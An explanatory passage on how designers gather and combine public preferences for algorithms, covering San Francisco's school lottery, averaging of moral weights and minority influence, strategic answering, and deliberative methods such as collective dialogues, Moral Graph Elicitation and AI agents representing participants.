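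### Does a list contain everything that matters?

Two families can submit the same list for different reasons. One ranks the school down the road first because they like it, and the other because they have no car and no school bus goes to the school they would prefer. The algorithm can give both their first choice, and the district will then count both as successes. In March 2026, 69% of families got their first choice and 96% got one of their top choices, according to KTVU's *SFUSD families learn school assignments in annual lottery*, but the district was already planning to replace the system.

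Parents also can't use a ranked list to ask the district for a new school or for improvements to an existing one. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their communities to reach good schools, and asked for strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources. A parent who agrees can rank the local school first, which looks like satisfaction with it, or rank a distant one first, which looks like a wish to travel.

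This wish seems to be common. SFUSD's *Community Engagement*, a summary of what families told the district, reports that most would prefer a school close to home, all else being equal, but many wouldn't accept one unless they thought it was good. Roberto Guzman Rivera, a parent at Guadalupe Elementary, asked in KALW's report why the district wasn't focusing on literacy and fully staffing its schools.

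Robertson and Salehi argue that the ranked list is the only way many parents communicate their needs to the district, because forming it already takes so much time. A defender of ranked lists could answer that they only need to fill places, since parents can express their wider opinions of the school system by voting for the school board or going to a meeting. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* records 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops in the redesign that ended in 2020. This defence works if the district actively seeks out, by other means, the parents who would otherwise communicate only through their lists, but not if it treats high match rates as proof that families are content.

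Ranked lists also protect some parents, for whom a list that leaves out most of what they want is still better than no choice. In KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), Adlah Chisti, a parent and former educator, describes taking two buses to get her child to a school outside her neighbourhood. Many schools in her neighbourhood have no counsellor or social worker on site, and she doubts the district's promise to improve them. Many African American and Latinx families had earlier told the district that assigning children by distance would harm those with the least resources.

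### Does combining the lists serve the group?

The third assumption is that combining everyone's preferences gives what is best for the group. An invented example shows how this can fail even when everybody gets their first choice. Two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 children and a school with 100 places. Fifteen better-off families in the South choose the North school for its reputation. Fifteen poorer families in the North choose the South school, perhaps because the North school treats children like theirs badly.

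| | North school | South school |
|---|---|---|
| Every child attends the local school | 70 better-off, 30 poorer | 30 better-off, 70 poorer |
| Every child attends their first choice | 85 better-off, 15 poorer | 15 better-off, 85 poorer |

Both schools end up more divided than their neighbourhoods. The poorer families' choice is plausible, since the parent advisory council reported that Black pupils faced racism in San Francisco's racially diverse classrooms. Robertson and Salehi cite the district's conclusion that schools would remain heavily segregated even if every child got their first choice. Children from areas with low test scores had priority and most got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools.

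The best reply is that the rules governing families' ranked lists matter more than the lists themselves. The San Francisco Examiner's *School board approves major overhaul of student assignment system* gives the district's estimates for the plan it adopted in 2020. Families would have chosen among eight to ten schools in a zone. The district called a school diverse if at least 15% of its pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

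| System | Schools that count as diverse |
|---|---|
| Citywide choice, 2018–19 | 69% |
| Choice within zones, with diversity rules | 90% (estimate) |
| Choice within zones, without diversity rules | 64% (estimate) |

Families would have expressed preferences under both versions of the zone plan, so the 26-point difference comes from the rules. The measure is crude, because a school where every child is poor counts as diverse, but the difference casts some doubt on how far choice itself caused the segregation. Mission Local's *Meet the S.F. school board candidates* (2026) reports that researchers in 2016 found schools more segregated than before the lottery, and SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) attributes increased segregation to the assignment system. A comparison over time can't easily separate the lottery's effect from changes in who lived in the city. Assigning children by neighbourhood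 would also reproduce neighbourhood segregation.

Somebody still has to decide whether diversity is worth pursuing and how much choice to give up for it. Matching algorithms are designed around the ideal that every child gets their first choice. Robertson and Salehi, following the economist Zoë Hitzig, point out that this is only one view of justice. Nobody can tell from the ranked lists whether the community shares it.

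In 2026, the San Francisco school board chose between two final options, both of which guaranteed a place near home. Option B also let families apply to any school with room, while Option C limited applications elsewhere mainly to special programmes. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 72% of nearly 3,000 survey respondents said Option B would meet their needs and 48% said Option C would. The board chose Option C by five votes to two. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) describes the decision as going against broad parent support.

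The two percentages add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them would have accepted either option. Board members argued that free choice favours families with the time to navigate the system and leaves other schools short of pupils and money. Parents at the meeting feared that less choice would hurt poorer families most. Both sides were worried about the same families, and an overall percentage can't show which side was right about them.

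### When preferences are useful

Robertson and Salehi think designers can still ask for preferences, and accept that collecting and combining them can build trust when the people involved have roughly equal power and resources. Their example is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants felt confident that the resulting models represented their beliefs, and the algorithm distributed the food better.

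The example doesn't quite fit the condition, since an organisation that gives food away and one that depends on it are hardly equals. The project may have worked because people took part in a series of studies and could see how their answers shaped the algorithm. If so, unequal groups could also benefit from stating their preferences, provided they get more than a single form to fill in.

Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools. A parent can say how much distance matters without visiting any schools. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) likewise hold that who can take part depends partly on how much effort a format demands and how much it lets people express. But somebody has to choose the factors families weight, and a factor such as "reputation" would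 bring back the old stereotypes.

They also suggest asking families about the algorithm's settings, such as whether siblings or neighbours should have priority. Two families can rank schools differently and both get what they want, but the order of priorities has to be the same for everybody, so the district would have to combine conflicting answers.

### How a minority fares under averaging

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out what happens to a minority when a designer averages people's weights. They start from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed estimating each participant's weights, averaging them and having the car follow the average.

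The model has two groups. The minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Doubling all of a group's weights changes none of its choices, so only the direction of its preferences matters, and we can draw each group's preferences as an arrow of length 1. If the options vary evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree about half of all choices, and groups whose arrows point in opposite directions disagree about everything. The designer follows the average arrow:

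$$\theta_C = \alpha\,\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

where $\theta_D$ is the minority's arrow and $\theta_A$ is the majority's. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then

$$\frac{\text{angle between } \theta_C \text{ and } \theta_A}{\text{angle between } \theta_D \text{ and } \theta_A}$$

This formula gives the following results when everybody answers honestly.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won if the groups disagree on half of choices (90°) | Disputes won if they disagree on five in six (150°) |
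|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 10% | 7% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. This is because only the direction of the average arrow affects decisions, and a minority arrow that points almost the opposite way mainly shortens the average arrow and hardly turns it.

In real groups, some members of the majority will side with the minority on some questions. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to keep the analysis simple, and maintain that the problem remains when opinions vary within groups. The exact percentages would change, though.

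### When people answer strategically

A simpler, invented case shows what happens when people stop answering honestly. Suppose a district has to choose a number from 0 to 1 for how much a child's need counts when a school is full, with the rest of the weight going to living nearby. Ninety per cent of families want 0.2 and 10% want 0.9.

| Rule and answers | Weight on need |
|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer), everyone honest | 0.2 |
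| Average, everyone honest | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Average, minority answers 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 |
| Average, minority answers 1.0 and majority answers 0.11 | 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.2 |

With a weight of 0.2 on need, a needier child gets the place only if their advantage in need is more than four times the other child's advantage in distance. Averaging everyone's honest answers lowers this to 2.7 times, a gain for the minority. But the majority can cancel that gain by answering 0.11, and the minority can't respond by raising its answer because it is already at the top of the scale.

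Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this in their model. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average back to exactly what it wants. So if the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute. Such a point exists only if the angle between the two groups' true preferences is less than

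$$180^\circ - \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The limit is about 174° for a minority of 10%, so only groups that disagree about almost everything would keep changing their answers forever. For a minority of 40%, the limit is about 138°.

A scale with fixed ends can give a minority some protection that the model does not. If the majority wanted a weight of 0.05 and the minority, a tenth of respondents, answered 1.0, the majority could not bring the average below 0.1 even if all of them answered 0.

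Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can sway the result without conspiring, as long as they know how large the groups are and where the average stands. A crowdworker who answers once usually knows neither and has nothing to gain, so the results that assume honest answers describe crowd surveys better. Parents with a child's school place at stake are more likely to try to sway the result, and many in San Francisco did, even though the algorithm was designed to make trying pointless. This is a fair argument for asking outsiders, but it applies only where people can see how to influence the result.

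#### Other ways to combine the answers

Taking the median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, because a family that wants 0.9 gains nothing by answering 1.0. But when two groups conflict, the median always gives the majority what it wants, even when everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a group could manipulate methods that minimise total regret, like the one proposed for hospital triage committees.

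Another rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and with a new draw for each decision, a 10% minority wins 10% of disputes on average. Freedman's second kidney algorithm came close to this rule because it drew new weights for each pair that joined the exchange. The rule is much less attractive for a decision that a district makes once and keeps for ten years, because one family's opinion would bind everyone.

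If 90% of a city wants a later start to the school day, losing the vote doesn't wrong the other 10%. The case for protecting a minority is stronger when its members bear most of the consequences, as parents under investigation do in child welfare, but a rule that counts every answer equally doesn't account for this.

### When the affected group is 3% of the sample

Suppose that 3% of a crowd sample are on dialysis and want a different kidney policy from everybody else. The median would not reflect their preference. They would win at most 2% of disputes under honest averaging in the two cases tabulated above, and 3% under a proportional rule. If the hospital system makes a single decision by random draw, they have a 97% chance of getting nothing.

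A census-matched sample would contain even fewer patients. Even a perfectly proportional sample may therefore leave an affected group without influence, and designers can't solve this by choosing a fairer average.

The designers could report the patients' answers separately, but a survey of 300 people would include nine patients, and the margin of error on a 50% result would be about 33 percentage points. Recruiting more patients would reduce that margin, but the designers would still have to decide how much the patients' answers should count, or give the groups a way to discuss the conflict, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. Unlike a survey, a discussion would give nine patients a chance to persuade some of the other 291 people.

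## Adding deliberation, conflict resolution and feedback

People who fill in a survey alone can't persuade one another, have no way to settle a disagreement, and rarely learn what happened to their answers. A designer can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons and information and may change their minds before deciding. For example, someone on dialysis might describe what three years of it are like to people who had only thought about patients' ages. If participants still disagree, a conflict resolution procedure determines what happens next, such as voting, drawing lots or looking for an option both sides can accept. Feedback means showing participants what their answers led to, such as which patients a set of weights would favour, preferably while they can still object. An argument on social media involves deliberation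 of a sort but has no procedure for ending it, while an election has a procedure and a public result but doesn't require voters to discuss anything.

Most AI projects that consult people include little deliberation, conflict resolution or feedback. In the review by Delgado and colleagues, 57 of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values did so only once, and one interviewee said that "participatory" often meant two hours. Only eight of all 80 projects let participants influence the model itself, for example by choosing which features it used. None had participants discuss early on how the process should work or what their role in it should be.

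Delgado and colleagues contrast social choice theory with deliberation theory. Social choice theory treats participation as collecting people's preferences and combining them mathematically. Deliberation theory developed partly in reaction, and its supporters object that people learn and revise their opinions, so a poll taken before they deliberate measures the wrong thing. Robertson and Salehi's critique of ranked school choices belongs to the deliberative tradition.

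### Collective dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a way to deliberate with hundreds of people at once. They used it to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three runs took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans from Prolific. The process has five steps:

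1. A moderator explains the issue to 250 to 300 people online and asks open questions. Everyone types an answer, then votes on some of the other people's answers.
2. Software finds the answers with support across demographic groups. The language model GPT-4 turns these into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers keep 7 to 15.
3. Experts suggest corrections.
4. Another 250 to 300 people read the draft, criticise it and give reasons for and against supporting it. The organisers revise it again.
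5. A further 1,000 people read the final version, along with the most widely shared reasons on each side, and vote on it.

Nobody could vote on several hundred answers, so each person votes on a few and a statistical model estimates the rest. Participants in a live dialogue also see what share of the group agreed with their own answer, but those in the self-paced version don't.

The procedure for disagreement is in the second step. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*, the answer's score is its support in the group that likes it least:

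$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots, a_{iN})$$

In this invented example, answer A is more popular overall, but answer B scores higher.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average (equal groups) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Answer B | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 60% |

When a designer averages everyone's weights, a small minority hardly affects the result. Under this rule, by contrast, even a small group can block an answer, but only if the organisers have defined it as a group. For the final vote, Konya and colleagues reported only groups with at least 100 members, a tenth of the sample, so people on dialysis wouldn't have counted as a group if they made up 3% of it.

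#### How much support was there?

Support for the finished guidelines was 75% on medical advice, 78% on vaccines and 81% on wars and conflicts. It was at least 70% in every age, gender, religious, racial, education and party group. Even on vaccines, 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans were in favour.

These figures are probably too high. In the final medical dialogue, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, and 26% were more concerned than excited. In a Pew survey of the public, the figures were 10% and 52%. Among the participants, 87% of the excited group supported the guidelines, compared with only 54% of the concerned group. Reweighting the sample to match Pew's figures lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure could be as much as ten points lower. The lowest support reported for any group also depends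 heavily on who defines the groups. The groups for which the process reported at least 70% support didn't include people more concerned than excited about AI, although they made up about half of Americans.

People also agreed most on the least contentious points. In the vaccine guidelines, 94% supported a clause that the assistant should always suggest seeing a medical professional, while 64% supported the one on what to say when there is no medical consensus. Doctors who reviewed the medical draft asked for a ranking of scientific sources, and the resulting clause had the second-lowest support of the 11, also 64%. Konya and colleagues concede that their process is meant to find consensus and doesn't directly handle questions that must be decided without it.

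#### Did people deliberate?

Konya and colleagues' evidence that people changed their minds comes from questions they asked before and after the dialogues. More participants said afterwards that the public has useful insights into how AI should answer hard questions, and support for a policy rose after people had rated its clauses one by one. These results show that people came to think better of the exercise and the policy it produced, but not that one person's reasons changed another's view of, say, whether a chatbot should suggest a diagnosis. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time reading alone.

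At the end, 87% of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 75% said they would trust the process. But they learned little about what their answers led to. The organisers recruited people separately for each dialogue, so someone with a good idea in the first might never see whether it was kept. Nobody got to try a chatbot that followed the finished guidelines.

### Asking which value is wiser

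*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that collects values through conversation with a language model. Five hundred Americans recruited through Prolific each spent about 15 minutes on the process. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or what they had paid attention to in a similar choice of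 their own. It used the answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, a link was added from the less wise value to the wiser one. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

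The researchers picked the winners using PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose many people think A is wiser than B, and a few think D is wiser than A. A wins a simple vote count, but under PageRank the support for A also counts indirectly towards D.

This could help an affected minority. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. No one had to decide beforehand who the experts were. The result covers only one value on one question, though, and that value came up in 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13.

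#### Fifteen votes per link

Few people judge each link. If 500 people judge three stories each, they make 1,500 judgements for 100 links, or at most 15 per link on average. A step that only 40% of Americans would call wiser still has about a one-in-five chance of winning a majority among 15 of them. PageRank then passes such a mistake on to every value further along the chain.

A more serious worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could probably make the opposite change sound wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. An easy test would be to write a story for each direction of a change and count how many people approve of both.

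In the survey, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, even if others had considered another value wiser. They judged the position after seeing their own value and two of its neighbours. The method scored higher on every relevant question than two 300-person exercises on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's comments. But the Polis users had no personal interview, so the difference may partly reflect how pleasant it is to be asked about your life and listened to.

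Participants were about as likely to pick a value that came from a different question (38.3%) as one that came from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people will pick them for almost anything.

#### Has the disagreement gone away?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are illusory. Two people may have different situations in mind, or may share a concern even though they use opposing slogans. Where the conflict is real, a third value can sometimes balance the other two. In about 4% of cases nothing resolved the conflict, and the graph makes no recommendation.

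This is plausible for advice. One participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder. The winning value in that part of the graph is for the chatbot to consider her relationship with her faith and her conscience. Someone who opposes abortion and someone who supports abortion rights could both accept that as a way to talk to her, and still disagree entirely about whether she should have an abortion or whether the law should allow it. The agreement comes partly from asking participants how the chatbot should advise her instead of asking them those questions.

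It would help less with a decision where one person must lose. If two patients need the same kidney, discussion can't give it to both. The researchers recognise this limit and suggest voting, or separate models for different people, when no balancing value exists.

### Would people accept a procedure that goes against them?

If some disagreements persist, people need a way to settle them that the losing side will accept. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk about how to settle such disagreements. The workers disagreed sharply on moral questions; for example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on such questions in the next ten years.

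The workers then rated seven ways to arrive at a good social policy: a representative government, a team of world-class experts, a debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking about the issue for a very long time, maximising happiness, choosing what most people consent to, and choosing what their friends and family agree with. On average they approved of all seven, rating representative government highest and choosing what their friends and family agree with lowest.

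Next, participants imagined a future in which everyone is smarter than today's smartest people, considers every perspective and wants the best solution, and they approved of the procedures even more. Approval fell when a procedure reached a conclusion opposite to their own, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, average approval stayed positive for every procedure except friends and family.

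Hobbhahn and colleagues see this as a reason to align AI with a way of resolving moral conflicts instead of with particular moral beliefs. But much of the agreement comes from the imagined future, in which people far wiser than you have considered everything. If they disagree with you, you have good reason to think you are wrong. A real committee gives you less reason to defer, and agreement weakened when the researchers described decisions by people with moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's, which is the usual situation of someone who has lost a vote. Most workers also expected the procedures to move closer to their own view, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

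The *Reflection Mechanisms* survey didn't mention AI, but in a 2023 follow-up the same researchers asked 1,000 Americans what values should go into AI assistants, government advisers and robots. According to *Aligned with who*, they concluded that the current default way of choosing an AI system's values would lead to the outcome respondents liked least. They also thought respondents may be open to AI aligned with a process for arriving at better values.

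#### When people actually lose

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when they experience losing a vote instead of imagining it. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific to vote on a $30 minimum wage, on using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and on considering domestic applicants for jobs before foreign ones. Each person then saw a simulated group decision that always went against them.

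The researchers varied two things. About half the participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half could use an interactive display that placed other participants along a scale of support. Users of the display had to open three people's profiles from different parts of the scale and could hear recordings of them describing their experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

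| | Interview | No interview |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 42 people | 44 people |
| No display | 48 people | 47 people |

The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. The regression includes an interaction between the display and the interview, so each column gives the effect of one on people who did not get the other.

| Outcome | Display only | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group decided | +0.77 | not significant |
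| Trusted the decision | +0.71 | not significant |
| Said they had learned about the topic | +0.93 | +0.47 |
| Felt heard | +0.29 (p = 0.06) | +0.51 |
| Would abide by the decision | +0.34 (p = 0.06) | not significant |
| Changed their support for the policies | +0.10 (not significant) | not significant |

Hearing other people's reasons made losing easier to accept but didn't measurably change anyone's position. It also didn't make participants significantly more curious about one another or more eager to talk. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest change of opinion.

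The interview made people feel heard but didn't make them trust the decision. This supports the suspicion that the high ratings for Moral Graph Elicitation came partly from the interview. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53), a quarter of its effect on the others, so a designer can't assume that the benefits of two good features will add up. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who have invested more in a process may be more resentful when they lose.

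Trust is also a risky goal. The researchers made every participant lose by choosing which profiles each one saw, so that the crowd appeared to be against them. Participants came to trust a result that the researchers had arranged. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company could do the same with a real decision, and its users would report just as much trust in a survey.

### Taking part or sending an agent

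Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared three formats directly in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 746 people from Prolific divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried all three formats, in random order and on randomly chosen topics.

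In "direct discussion", the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people, while another AI drafted the budget. In "pluralistic agents", an AI interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf in a similar discussion. In the third format, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget, taking into account mock interviews with four invented people.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but this is from only one of their three satisfaction measures, and the other two give lower figures. The table shows how far each format beat the single AI, in standardised units.

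| Measure | Direct discussion | Agents | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | about 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | about 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

The difference in perceived fairness between direct discussion and the agents wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.12, so if people do think it's fairer to speak for themselves, the effect is small.

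Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion directly and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. We shouldn't credit all of this change to good arguments, because the repeated kidney studies found that people change their answers even with no discussion in between. The 1.5-point gap between the two is better evidence that taking part directly makes a difference, but it is small.

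Participants did not talk to one another in any of the formats. They split evenly on how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, but they were guessing. Real people can be both more persuasive and more unpleasant than four chatbots.

### The case against deliberation

Deliberation costs more than a survey. The collective dialogues cost between $9,500 and $12,000 a run, or $6 to $8 a person, compared with a dollar for the kidney questionnaire. Those figures cover only the recruitment of participants, not two weeks of the organisers' time. The dialogues are still much cheaper than a citizens' assembly, in which a cross-section of the public learns about an issue and discusses it in person, often over months. A $300,000 assembly of 150 people costs $2,000 a person. Neither method is worth the money when nearly everyone already agrees and understands the question.

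Longer processes also lose more participants. About 90% of people completed each single-session collective dialogue, but in the five-session kidney study, the answers of only 29% of those who began were usable. If the people who drop out are busier or less interested in the subject, a deliberation can end up with a less representative sample than a quick survey.

Another objection is that confident speakers dominate discussion. Anthis and colleagues cite critics who have long argued that discussion favours people with status and education, and research showing that speaking time in groups is often split very unequally by status and gender. Typing under an alias helps, since nobody can interrupt or see who is writing. In a collective dialogue, everyone answers the same question before voting, so a talkative person can't take up the others' time.

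But AI agents can bring the problem back. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - g_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority *k*, and $g_k$ is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got 25 for each would score 80.

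People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state its preferences in numbers. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later also did better, and those running on Claude Opus 5 did better than those running on four other models. A participant who knew which instructions worked could exploit them, and one who could afford a better model might have an advantage without trying. With human participants, the researchers limited the agents' messages and told the agents to be honest, but one person still felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

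#### Who steers

The person or program running the discussion can also influence the result. In the collective dialogues, the organisers wrote the educational material, found the experts through their personal networks and decided which draft clauses to keep. Two organisers who each picked ten clauses from the same 35 could produce policies with nothing in common. Konya and colleagues list this among their method's weaknesses and propose stricter rules and more transparency.

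A language model's influence is harder to see. GPT-4 wrote the clauses in the collective dialogues, and both the cards and the stories in Moral Graph Elicitation. Chatbots lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so a model that rewrites a religious participant's answer as a list may shift it slightly towards those values. Klingefjord and colleagues let people edit the list, which is a good precaution, but it doesn't prevent the model from influencing the stories that other people read later.

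A model that helps people agree can also make agreement too easy. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write general policy statements, and the agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because in a budget one priority can gain only if another loses. Forcing a similar trade-off would suit human deliberation. People who all support "balanced information" on vaccines may find out how much they disagree once they have to decide which of two conflicting studies the chatbot should mention first.

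These are reasons to design deliberation carefully, but a questionnaire isn't neutral either, since its author chooses the options and respondents have no chance to object.

### A better format doesn't fix the sample

The collective dialogues, Moral Graph Elicitation and both 2026 experiments recruited their participants through Prolific. Online participants can therefore explain their views, read other people's reasons and criticise a draft, rather than only choosing between two patients, if someone builds the tools and pays for their time.

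A better format doesn't make crowd workers the right people to ask. The collective dialogues, like other Prolific samples, had too few Hispanic and religious participants, and discussion can't supply arguments that nobody in the group would think of. A study can also choose the right people but use the wrong format, for example by only letting dialysis patients tick boxes.

Deliberation makes chatbot use in online samples a worse problem, because it asks participants for written reasons, which a chatbot can supply. If a third of participants paste in a chatbot's answer, as in the summarising task on Prolific, the others will weigh the chatbot's reasons believing they come from fellow citizens. Recorded speech, which Fulay and colleagues used, is somewhat harder to fake, and participants said that hearing the others' voices made them seem real.

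These methods do not require a crowd platform, however. A hospital could run a collective dialogue with patients, donors and nurses, define each as a group so that none could be outvoted unnoticed, and later show them whom the resulting weights had favoured. Recruiting these participants would cost much more than $8 per person.
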